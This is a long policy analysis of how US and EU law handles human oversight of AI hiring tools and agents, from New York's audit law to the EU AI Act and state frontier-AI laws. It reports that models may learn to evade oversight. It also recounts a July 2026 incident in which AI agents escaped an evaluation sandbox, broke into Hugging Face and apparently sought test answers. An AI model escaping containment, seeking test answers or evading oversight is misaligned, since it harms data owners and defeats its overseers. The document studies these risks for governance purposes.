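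A longer search found more audits but much the same pattern. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of this software doesn't score people, so the gap between these figures overstates evasion. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, and the paper showed that including the missing people could often have pushed a tool's ratio below 0.8.

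### The State Comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

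The city relied mainly on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Complaints would be rare even with a perfect hotline, since rejected applicants seldom know that a program scored them, let alone how much weight the score had.

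All 32 companies had published audits, and the city had found the companies through lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Even a flawless review of those audits would have missed every employer that had avoided the law by asserting that a human decides. To find them, officials would have to ask companies with no audit how they use their software. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the city had this power but rarely used it.

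The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells help with these audits, expect more consistent enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also predicts this, because the department has since gained staff, money and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. That list would also help inspectors if the city required employers to record, for each tool, who can depart from its scores and how often they do.

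### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software also gives weight to human review, but it asks what the product allows the human to do. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace;
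- it works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that recommends an antibiotic might qualify if it shows the doctor the guideline, the patient's allergies and the other facts behind the choice. A program that gives only the drug's name would fail the last condition. A program meant for emergencies in which the doctor has no time to check would usually fail it too.

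In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options. It had previously treated such software as a device. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against the software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A doctor who sees one option has nothing to compare it with, and so depends more on the explanation on the screen.

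It is easier to check compliance with this test than with New York's, because an official can read the product's screens and instructions without visiting a hospital. But the product stays exempt even if a doctor never reads the explanation, and the maker is the first to judge whether its product qualifies. The FDA may never notice a maker that wrongly believes its software is exempt, much as the city may never notice an employer that wrongly believes a human decides.

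### The same X-ray, with and without a radiologist

Software that reads medical images is regulated even when a doctor reviews its output. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, sells ChestEye, which analyses chest X-rays and gives its findings to a radiologist, who remains responsible for the report. It also sells ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022. ChestLink issues the report itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reports on the rest.

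Like the invoice agent's two settings, the two X-ray products differ in whether a person makes the decision. Neither could use the American exemption, because both analyse medical images, and European law also treats both as medical devices. The difference affects what the maker has to prove. For an aid, the natural question is whether radiologists read X-rays better with it than without it. For an autonomous reader, the software's own errors matter most, because nobody will catch a tumour it misses in an X-ray it reports as normal.

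The FDA applied that second standard in 2018 to IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes without a specialist interpreting the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. If a specialist had been involved, the maker would have needed a different study, but it would still have had to test the program. In New York, an employer can skip testing if its recruiters give the score slightly less weight.

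### Whether the human makes a difference

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use advice from algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies also do harm by legitimising tools too flawed to use and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff.

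An experiment on hiring supports the first part of his argument. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The vacancies weren't real, and a manager who will have to work with the new employee may consider the candidates more carefully. But having a stake in the result doesn't guarantee attention, since users of coding agents approve nearly every prompt even when working on their own projects.

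The evidence for Green's second point is more indirect. Local Law 144 offers some, because a recruiter's involvement can exempt a biased tool from its audit even if the recruiter then follows the tool's output. Article 22 has a similar effect, since a person loses the right to contest an automated decision once a human has genuinely taken part. Neither law shows that employers would abandon flawed tools if human review no longer protected them legally.

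Courts and regulators can answer Green's objection by distinguishing real review from token review. They can ask whether the reviewer had the authority to change the result, enough time to consider it, and information beyond the score. Uber's case failed on this kind of inquiry, and California's definition includes most of these criteria. A company's records can provide much of the evidence. If a recruiter confirmed 400 rejections in two minutes, or has not departed from the program's ranking in a year, a claim of meaningful involvement is hard to believe.

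These tests catch the worst cases, but they check only whether reviewers have the authority, time and information to judge independently, not whether they do. The participants in the hiring experiment would have passed them. They had the candidates' CVs and were free to ignore the AI, but most still followed it.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the tool is fit for the purpose and that the planned human oversight works. An employer could similarly test its own oversight at low cost. It could slip 20 deliberately wrong scores into a month's applications, count how many the recruiter corrects, and restore the right scores before anyone receives a rejection. A city inspector could ask for that count from any employer that says a human decides, including one that has never published an audit.

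## The EU AI Act: one agent, several legal classes

Under the EU's AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" even if a recruiter studies every ranking. Supervision affects what the program's maker and the employer must do, but it doesn't change the program's legal class. Under New York's and California's hiring rules, by contrast, an employer can take its software out of scope by giving a recruiter enough say in the decision.

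The Act entered into force in August 2024 and has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, says the existing definitions cover them, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, and it usually has an interface, which makes it count as an AI system.

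*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The model's developer is responsible for the model. If the agent is high-risk, its provider (the company that sells it under its own name) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) each have duties for the agent.

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring agent on another company's model and sells it to a European employer with 400 applicants for a job. At first the agent files CVs for a recruiter, and later it ranks the candidates. Then an administrator changes a setting, and the agent starts rejecting the lowest-ranked candidates without human approval.

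### The model: the 10²⁵ threshold and designation

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

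The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. One of the criteria covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission thinks these factors can be decisive. It could therefore designate a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations if the model were unusually good at working alone with tools.

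Autonomy here means what the model is capable of, so the hiring agent's model stays in the same class whether the employer requires approval for every rejection or for none.

The agent's vendor could become a model provider by training the model further, but Commission guidelines set the threshold at one third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the vendor would have to use more than 10²⁵, far more than it would need to teach a model about CVs. Nannini and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't bind courts and that critics find the threshold both too broad and too narrow.

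A voluntary code of practice asks developers of systemic-risk models to consider how others will use those models in agents. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) want the AI Office to explain how much developers are expected to consider, since they have to assess "foreseeable" uses in products they haven't seen.

### The system: intended purpose decides the class

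An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its intended purpose. The annex covers uses in eight areas, including education, credit, policing and employment. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Whether anyone uses the function doesn't matter either, because a provider has to classify its system before selling it. An agent sold with a ranking feature is therefore high-risk even if a customer uses it only to file CVs.

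Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of nine types of agent, one that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also judges whether people are creditworthy. A firm could let the invoice agent pay 9,000 dollars at a time without approval and remain outside the high-risk rules. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the list's eight areas, and paying suppliers doesn't fall within any of them.

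### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if its only task is one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- preparing for an assessment that comes later, for instance by indexing files.

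A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will do a job, never qualifies. Sorting CVs by type of degree is not necessarily profiling, but sorting them by how promising the applicants look would be.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules. A provider also can't avoid those rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. If one part extracts qualifications and another compares them with the job description, the European Commission would judge them together.

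Human involvement can help to show that a task is preparatory, but the provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output.

### Oversight by design, and duties in use

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. A hiring agent that can reject applicants on its own therefore needs stronger safeguards than one that only ranks them, although both are high-risk.

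Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Act because its separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights doesn't cover private employers' hiring systems.

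Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and it affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. An employer that became the provider would need its own risk management, technical documents and conformity assessment. Few employers could produce these without the vendor's help. The vendor generally has to help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

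### The hiring agent, step by step

The vendor first sells the agent only to extract information from CVs and file it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's draft gives almost exactly this use as an example of an exemption. The vendor must document and register the exemption, and the employer has no high-risk duties.

The classification of CV filing is not fully settled. The draft calls it a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview on its website, lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as high-risk. The draft and the overview can be reconciled if "sorting" means ranking candidates by merit, but a vendor would want written confirmation of that reading.

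Once the agent ranks candidates, it no longer qualifies for the exemption and is high-risk. If the vendor sells ranking as a feature, the vendor is the provider and the employer is a deployer. If the vendor has consistently excluded ranking and the employer sets it up anyway, the employer has probably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider.

The administrator's change of setting doesn't alter the class, because the agent was already high-risk, but it may change who has the provider's duties. If the vendor planned for unattended rejection and showed in its conformity assessment that oversight would still work, the vendor stays responsible as provider, and the employer must use the setting as the instructions require. If the assessment relied on a recruiter approving each rejection, removing that approval affects compliance with Article 14, and the employer has probably made a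 substantial modification.

| What the agent does | Did the vendor foresee it? | Class | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files CVs | Yes | Exempt | The vendor, but only to document and register the exemption |
| Ranks candidates | Yes, as a feature it sells | High-risk | The vendor |
| Ranks candidates | No, it consistently excluded this use | High-risk | Probably the employer |
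| Rejects candidates unaided | Yes, and it assessed the setting | High-risk | The vendor |
| Rejects candidates unaided | No, it assessed the agent only with a recruiter's approval | High-risk | Probably the employer |

The setting matters more under Article 22 of the GDPR, which would clearly apply to rejections that nobody reviewed.

The Act leaves some cases unclear, such as when a vendor includes the setting in its product but tells customers not to use it for hiring. An employer that turned it on for hiring would breach its duty to follow the instructions, but it's unclear whether using a setting the vendor supplied also counts as modifying the system. The vendor could hardly claim that nobody could have expected a customer to use it. But the legal definition depends on whether the change was foreseen in the conformity assessment, which the vendor wrote.

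Vendors therefore have a reason to assess only the supervised mode, which is easier to defend, and leave customers to bear the risk of the unsupervised one. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring vendors to assess every setting a customer can reach. American export law does something similar for encryption that a customer can switch on from a menu. The European Commission says in its draft that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

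An inspector would have more records to examine than New York's inspectors do. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help identify a possible substantial modification, so the log should include the time the administrator changed the setting. The inspector could compare that entry with the vendor's assessment.

### When the agent is sold for everything

Many employers will use a general office agent instead of a hiring product. A recruiter could attach 400 CVs and type "rank these for the sales job". Under the draft guidelines, the agent's legal class depends on how the vendor markets it. If the vendor's materials present the agent as suitable for all sorts of work and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't remove it from the intended purpose if the advertisements show the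 agent screening applicants.

DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that vendors may find it hard to rebut. Hogan Lovells calls it a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agents, and the businesses using them, under the high-risk rules. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that uses such an agent only to summarise meetings could be classed as the deployer of a high-risk system. But the alternative would let a vendor profit from sales to recruiters while disclaiming recruitment use in a document they seldom read.

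If a vendor does exclude hiring everywhere, the recruiter's one-line request might change the agent's purpose and make her employer the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody changed a setting. Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems, but it doesn't say whether a single request is enough to change their purpose. Vendors could prevent much of this by having the agent refuse to rank applicants, which would also be better evidence of their intentions than a contract term.

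### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the list and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original date. It is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

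One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

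The Commission also published its draft guidelines more than three months late, in May 2026, and has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final version won't bind courts.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

The test for substantial modification works best when someone changes the system at a known moment, but an agent's behaviour can also shift while it runs. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

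In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a summary of the paper for providers, Smith writes that it isn't a substantial modification when an agent chooses among documented tools or learns from what it reads during a task, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. Further training of the weights after the sale may be a substantial modification, unless the conformity assessment anticipated it. Smith regards emergent changes as the hardest case, for example when an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or carries memories from one session to the next.

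The hiring agent might store which candidates the recruiter preferred in January and, by June, rank graduates of two universities above everyone else, even though nobody had changed a setting or retrained the model. If the vendor can't reconstruct what the agent stored and when, it can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when the vendor assessed it.

The conclusion applies only to drift that the provider cannot trace. Smith describes how a provider can make drift traceable by limiting the agent to a fixed catalogue of tools, keeping a memory that an engineer can replay, and automatically comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the version assessed. A hiring vendor could also wipe the memory after each vacancy. These measures would make the agent less adaptable, which some customers will dislike, but they don't require a technical breakthrough.

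Smith calls the conclusion "the legal position now". It is a persuasive interpretation of the requirements, because a provider can hardly vouch for behaviour it can't detect. But nobody can enforce those requirements against a hiring agent before December 2027.

### Whether people can stop an agent or undo what it did

Article 14 requires a "stop button" or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that this assumes too much, because an agent that places orders or moves money may finish before anyone reaches the button, and may leave no safe state to return to. They also think the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, whereas controlling an agent depends on tools such as automatic logs and alarms for unusual behaviour.

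Automated systems can do harm quickly, as Knight Capital's losses showed. The hiring agent could send 300 rejections in a minute. The employer could write to the candidates again, but some might already have accepted other jobs.

Article 14 allows a different kind of control, however, because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, it requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. They argue that where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and a person must be able to intervene before it happens. The agent could hold its rejections until morning while it continues arranging interviews, which don't depend on the rejections. An employer could then stop a bad batch of rejections without halting the agent's other work.

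The hold must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Nannini and colleagues warn that models may have learned to evade oversight, either from their training data or because training rewarded it, so instructing an agent to wait for approval does not guarantee that it will. Jason Lemkin's code freeze failed because no control outside the conversation enforced it. The hiring vendor can make the agent unable to send a rejection until the hold expires or a recruiter approves the rejection.

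Someone still has to review the queue, and a recruiter who has ten minutes each morning for 300 rejections could become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent. The legal scholar Fink, cited by Nannini and colleagues, uses the term.

### The proposal to classify agents by autonomy

If autonomy makes an agent more dangerous, the law could classify agents partly by how autonomous they are. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by a European think tank, proposes five levels. At the lowest two, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user bears most of the liability. Liability begins to shift to developers at levels three and four. At level five, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, developers bear much more of it. The proposal is based on the UK's law on self-driving cars.

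Interface's proposal concerns who pays for harm and would not replace the AI Act's risk classes. Interface argues that liability should follow control, so a user who can't influence what an agent does shouldn't be liable for it.

The comparison with cars fails when the user controls the autonomy level. A British driver will get immunity only while using a feature that the government has authorised, and can't gain it by looking away from the road. The employer's administrator can raise the hiring agent's autonomy in seconds. If that shifted liability to the vendor, the employer would gain legal protection by supervising less. Interface leaves users responsible for how they configure an agent, which would help, but a court would then have to examine who chose the setting instead of relying on the level.

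Autonomy would be an awkward basis for the Act's risk classes too. A provider has to classify its product before selling it, but an agent can change autonomy levels several times a day. An employer could also lower the level by adding a recruiter who approves the agent's decisions without reviewing them. The argument for using autonomy is that it would cover agents such as the invoice payer, which the Act's list of purposes leaves out. Legislators could cover those agents more directly by extending the duty to provide human oversight to any agent that takes irreversible actions above a set value, whatever its purpose.

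### Enforcement so far

The Act has banned certain practices, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to fine model developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Digital Omnibus has expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

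Nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26, so there is no record of how authorities treat an administrator who changes a setting. Some hiring agents may remain exempt even after those duties take effect, because the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. An employer could argue that switching on an existing setting doesn't change the design.

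When enforcement starts, authorities will depend heavily on providers' own classifications. The EU database should make the authorities' work easier than it is in New York. A vendor that claims the exemption for minor tasks must register its product, so an inspector can search for hiring tools and ask for the vendor's reasoning. But a vendor that thinks its product is not on the list doesn't have to register it, and an inspector would have to find that product some other way.

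## Laws aimed at frontier AI developers

Inspectors already know which companies train the most capable AI models, though they may have trouble finding every hiring tool on sale in Europe. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count between five and ten such companies in the United States. They argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to these companies because of the kind of company they are, not because of a particular model or use. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that partly take this approach.

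### Why not regulate the model or the use?

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, shows how a law that applies only to models above a training threshold can miss capable ones. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which beat other models at maths and programming mainly because it reasoned for longer before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also did better than many frontier models in those subjects, but the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

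This extra reasoning happens each time someone uses the model. An operator can get better results from the same weights by paying for more reasoning, so a model's capability depends partly on its configuration.

Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed run, or run a model that keeps learning after release. Each state could answer differently, and a developer near the threshold would prefer a definition that kept it below. A law could instead name a dangerous ability, such as a tendency to deceive, but developers would have a reason not to look for it.

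Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why compute thresholds once made sense. For several years, models predictably became more capable with more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Regulators could estimate roughly what a training run would produce, and could identify the companies planning one from their purchases of chips and energy. If progress comes from other methods, a compute threshold becomes a poor guide to how capable a model will be and which companies are planning to build it.

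Caputo wrote in early 2025, when researchers disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits, so his argument is conditional. The state laws partly account for his argument, because they count the computing used in later training as well as in the original run, but not the computing used to answer questions. Caputo also expects many more companies to reach the frontier if pretraining matters less. That would also be a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, which works best when there are few companies to watch.

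Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use trigger is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs or to services such as loans. They think an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. They also point out that users can't deal with dangers that arise in training. The firm with the invoice agent, for example, has no practical way to test whether its model has learned to deceive people.

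### A spending trigger, and the duties that could follow

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They expect a spending threshold to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

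They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The safety of a widely used AI model likewise depends on its developer's continuing work, such as watching for new attacks. A developer can also create dangers unrelated to its model's properties, for example by letting a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or by failing to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

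The proposal specifies whom to regulate but not how strictly. The lightest rules would require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities they discover. The strictest would have government inspectors watch developers as closely as they watch nuclear power plants. In between, a law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

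If a law applies to developers rather than individual models, nobody has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it trains or runs, and report major decisions as it makes them. The EU AI Act's test for substantial modification, by contrast, requires comparing a system with an earlier version.

### What a spending trigger would miss

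A company that spends $100 million could still build a dangerous model. It could save much of the cost of original research by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Capabilities also quickly become cheaper without distillation. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in maths and programming a few months after o1 came out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and keep entity-based rules for dangers that appear first at the frontier. This division is reasonable, but entity-based rules can at best delay a danger that cheaper models will soon pose as well.

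They are more convincing on evasion. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. With so few companies involved, a sudden reorganisation would also be obvious.

Large developers also see little of how customers run their agents, so they could hardly promise a regulator that a clerk approves every payment at the invoice firm. A law could require developers to report what they can see, such as the share of sessions on their own products that run without human approval. Regulating the customer's approval settings would still require a rule aimed at the customer or at a gateway such as its bank.

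### Three state laws with a two-part trigger

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on frontier AI safety. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws combine a model threshold with a revenue test. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier developer". Such a company must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report serious incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the law's duties. For example,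 it must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
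| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York column is based on the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and most of the Illinois column is based on its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's maximum penalty comes from the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). New York first defined covered developers by their spending on computing, but lawmakers agreed to replace this with the revenue test when the governor signed the law (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

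Thresholds based on revenue and on research spending can treat the same company differently. A new company with $3 billion from investors might spend $2 billion on training before it has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it in full, but the state laws would impose only their lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors.

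These laws always place the duties on the developer. DWT notes that under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The law therefore does not cover the invoice firm or the vendor of its agent, whatever approval limit they set.

The definition of catastrophic risk does mention supervision. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Whether a model is supervised therefore affects which dangers a developer must assess, but not which developers the law covers.

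President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. DWT expects New York's and California's laws to be prime targets.

### Who decides what is safe enough

The state laws require each large developer to define, in its framework, the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe what it will do about that risk. The laws set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer must follow its framework, but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

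Hadfield calls this kind of arrangement a democratic deficit, because private companies decide how much risk everyone else must accept. The arrangement can also reward vague promises. If one developer promises to cut its test systems off from the internet and check them every day, another promises only "appropriate precautions", and both have the same accident, the first has probably broken the law and the second may not have.

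A legislature would struggle to write better standards itself. Hadfield points out that researchers have no established science for measuring what these models might do, whereas drug regulators have one for clinical trials. The state laws at least make a company's published promises binding.

Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial stake in the developer or being paid based on the result. Auditors assess whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether its thresholds are low enough.

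Hadfield would have the government choose the outcome developers must meet. It might decide, for example, that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing private firms, licensed and supervised by the government, would design the tests and check developers against them. Illinois's auditors could grow into that role, but the state would first have to choose an outcome.

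### Internal use: when the developer is also the operator

A developer can use a powerful model internally long before selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes models that write a company's code, launch training runs and help design its next models. Companies sometimes use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Such a model may have access to systems that no customer's agent could reach, and it may have fewer safeguards.

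The same company trains the model, configures it and decides how closely people watch it, so responsibility is much clearer than in the invoice agent's supply chain. But a law that applies only when a company sells something won't cover this use.

Under California's law, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. But a large developer's framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar requirements.

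Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in laws of this kind:

- **Unclear scope.** Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the laws don't define the word. If 30 researchers use a model for a month, the developer decides whether that counts.
- **Fixed checks on changing systems.** A developer can retrain an internal model every week or connect it to new tools, while its summaries arrive every quarter.
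- **Missing information.** Customers and outside researchers notice problems in products on sale. They can't see internal systems, and the state receives summaries, not the underlying test results.

They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits should narrow the third gap. The EU AI Act may have a broader scope, since it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those built and used solely for scientific research.

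### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for test answers.

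**The model.** OpenAI was still testing these models, so a rule requiring approval before release would not yet have applied. A rule triggered by training compute could have applied, but it would have needed duties that covered testing.

**The configuration.** The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, during experiments, OpenAI omits or removes safeguards that it includes in its public products. It also alleges that the test environment was flawed and poorly monitored. A rule requiring secure isolation and live monitoring would have addressed the failure most directly, and OpenAI has since said it is strengthening both. But before July, an inspector could have discovered the problem only by examining OpenAI's internal systems.

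OpenAI was both developer and operator here. If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that its agents had acted autonomously. The prospect of liability might have made OpenAI more careful, but Hugging Face could sue only after the damage was done.

SB 53 was written for companies like OpenAI, and it required OpenAI's framework to cover the risk of models getting around oversight. That did not prevent the break-in, and OpenAI may not have had to report it to the state. Under the law, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and the published accounts mention neither. Property damage counts only above the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

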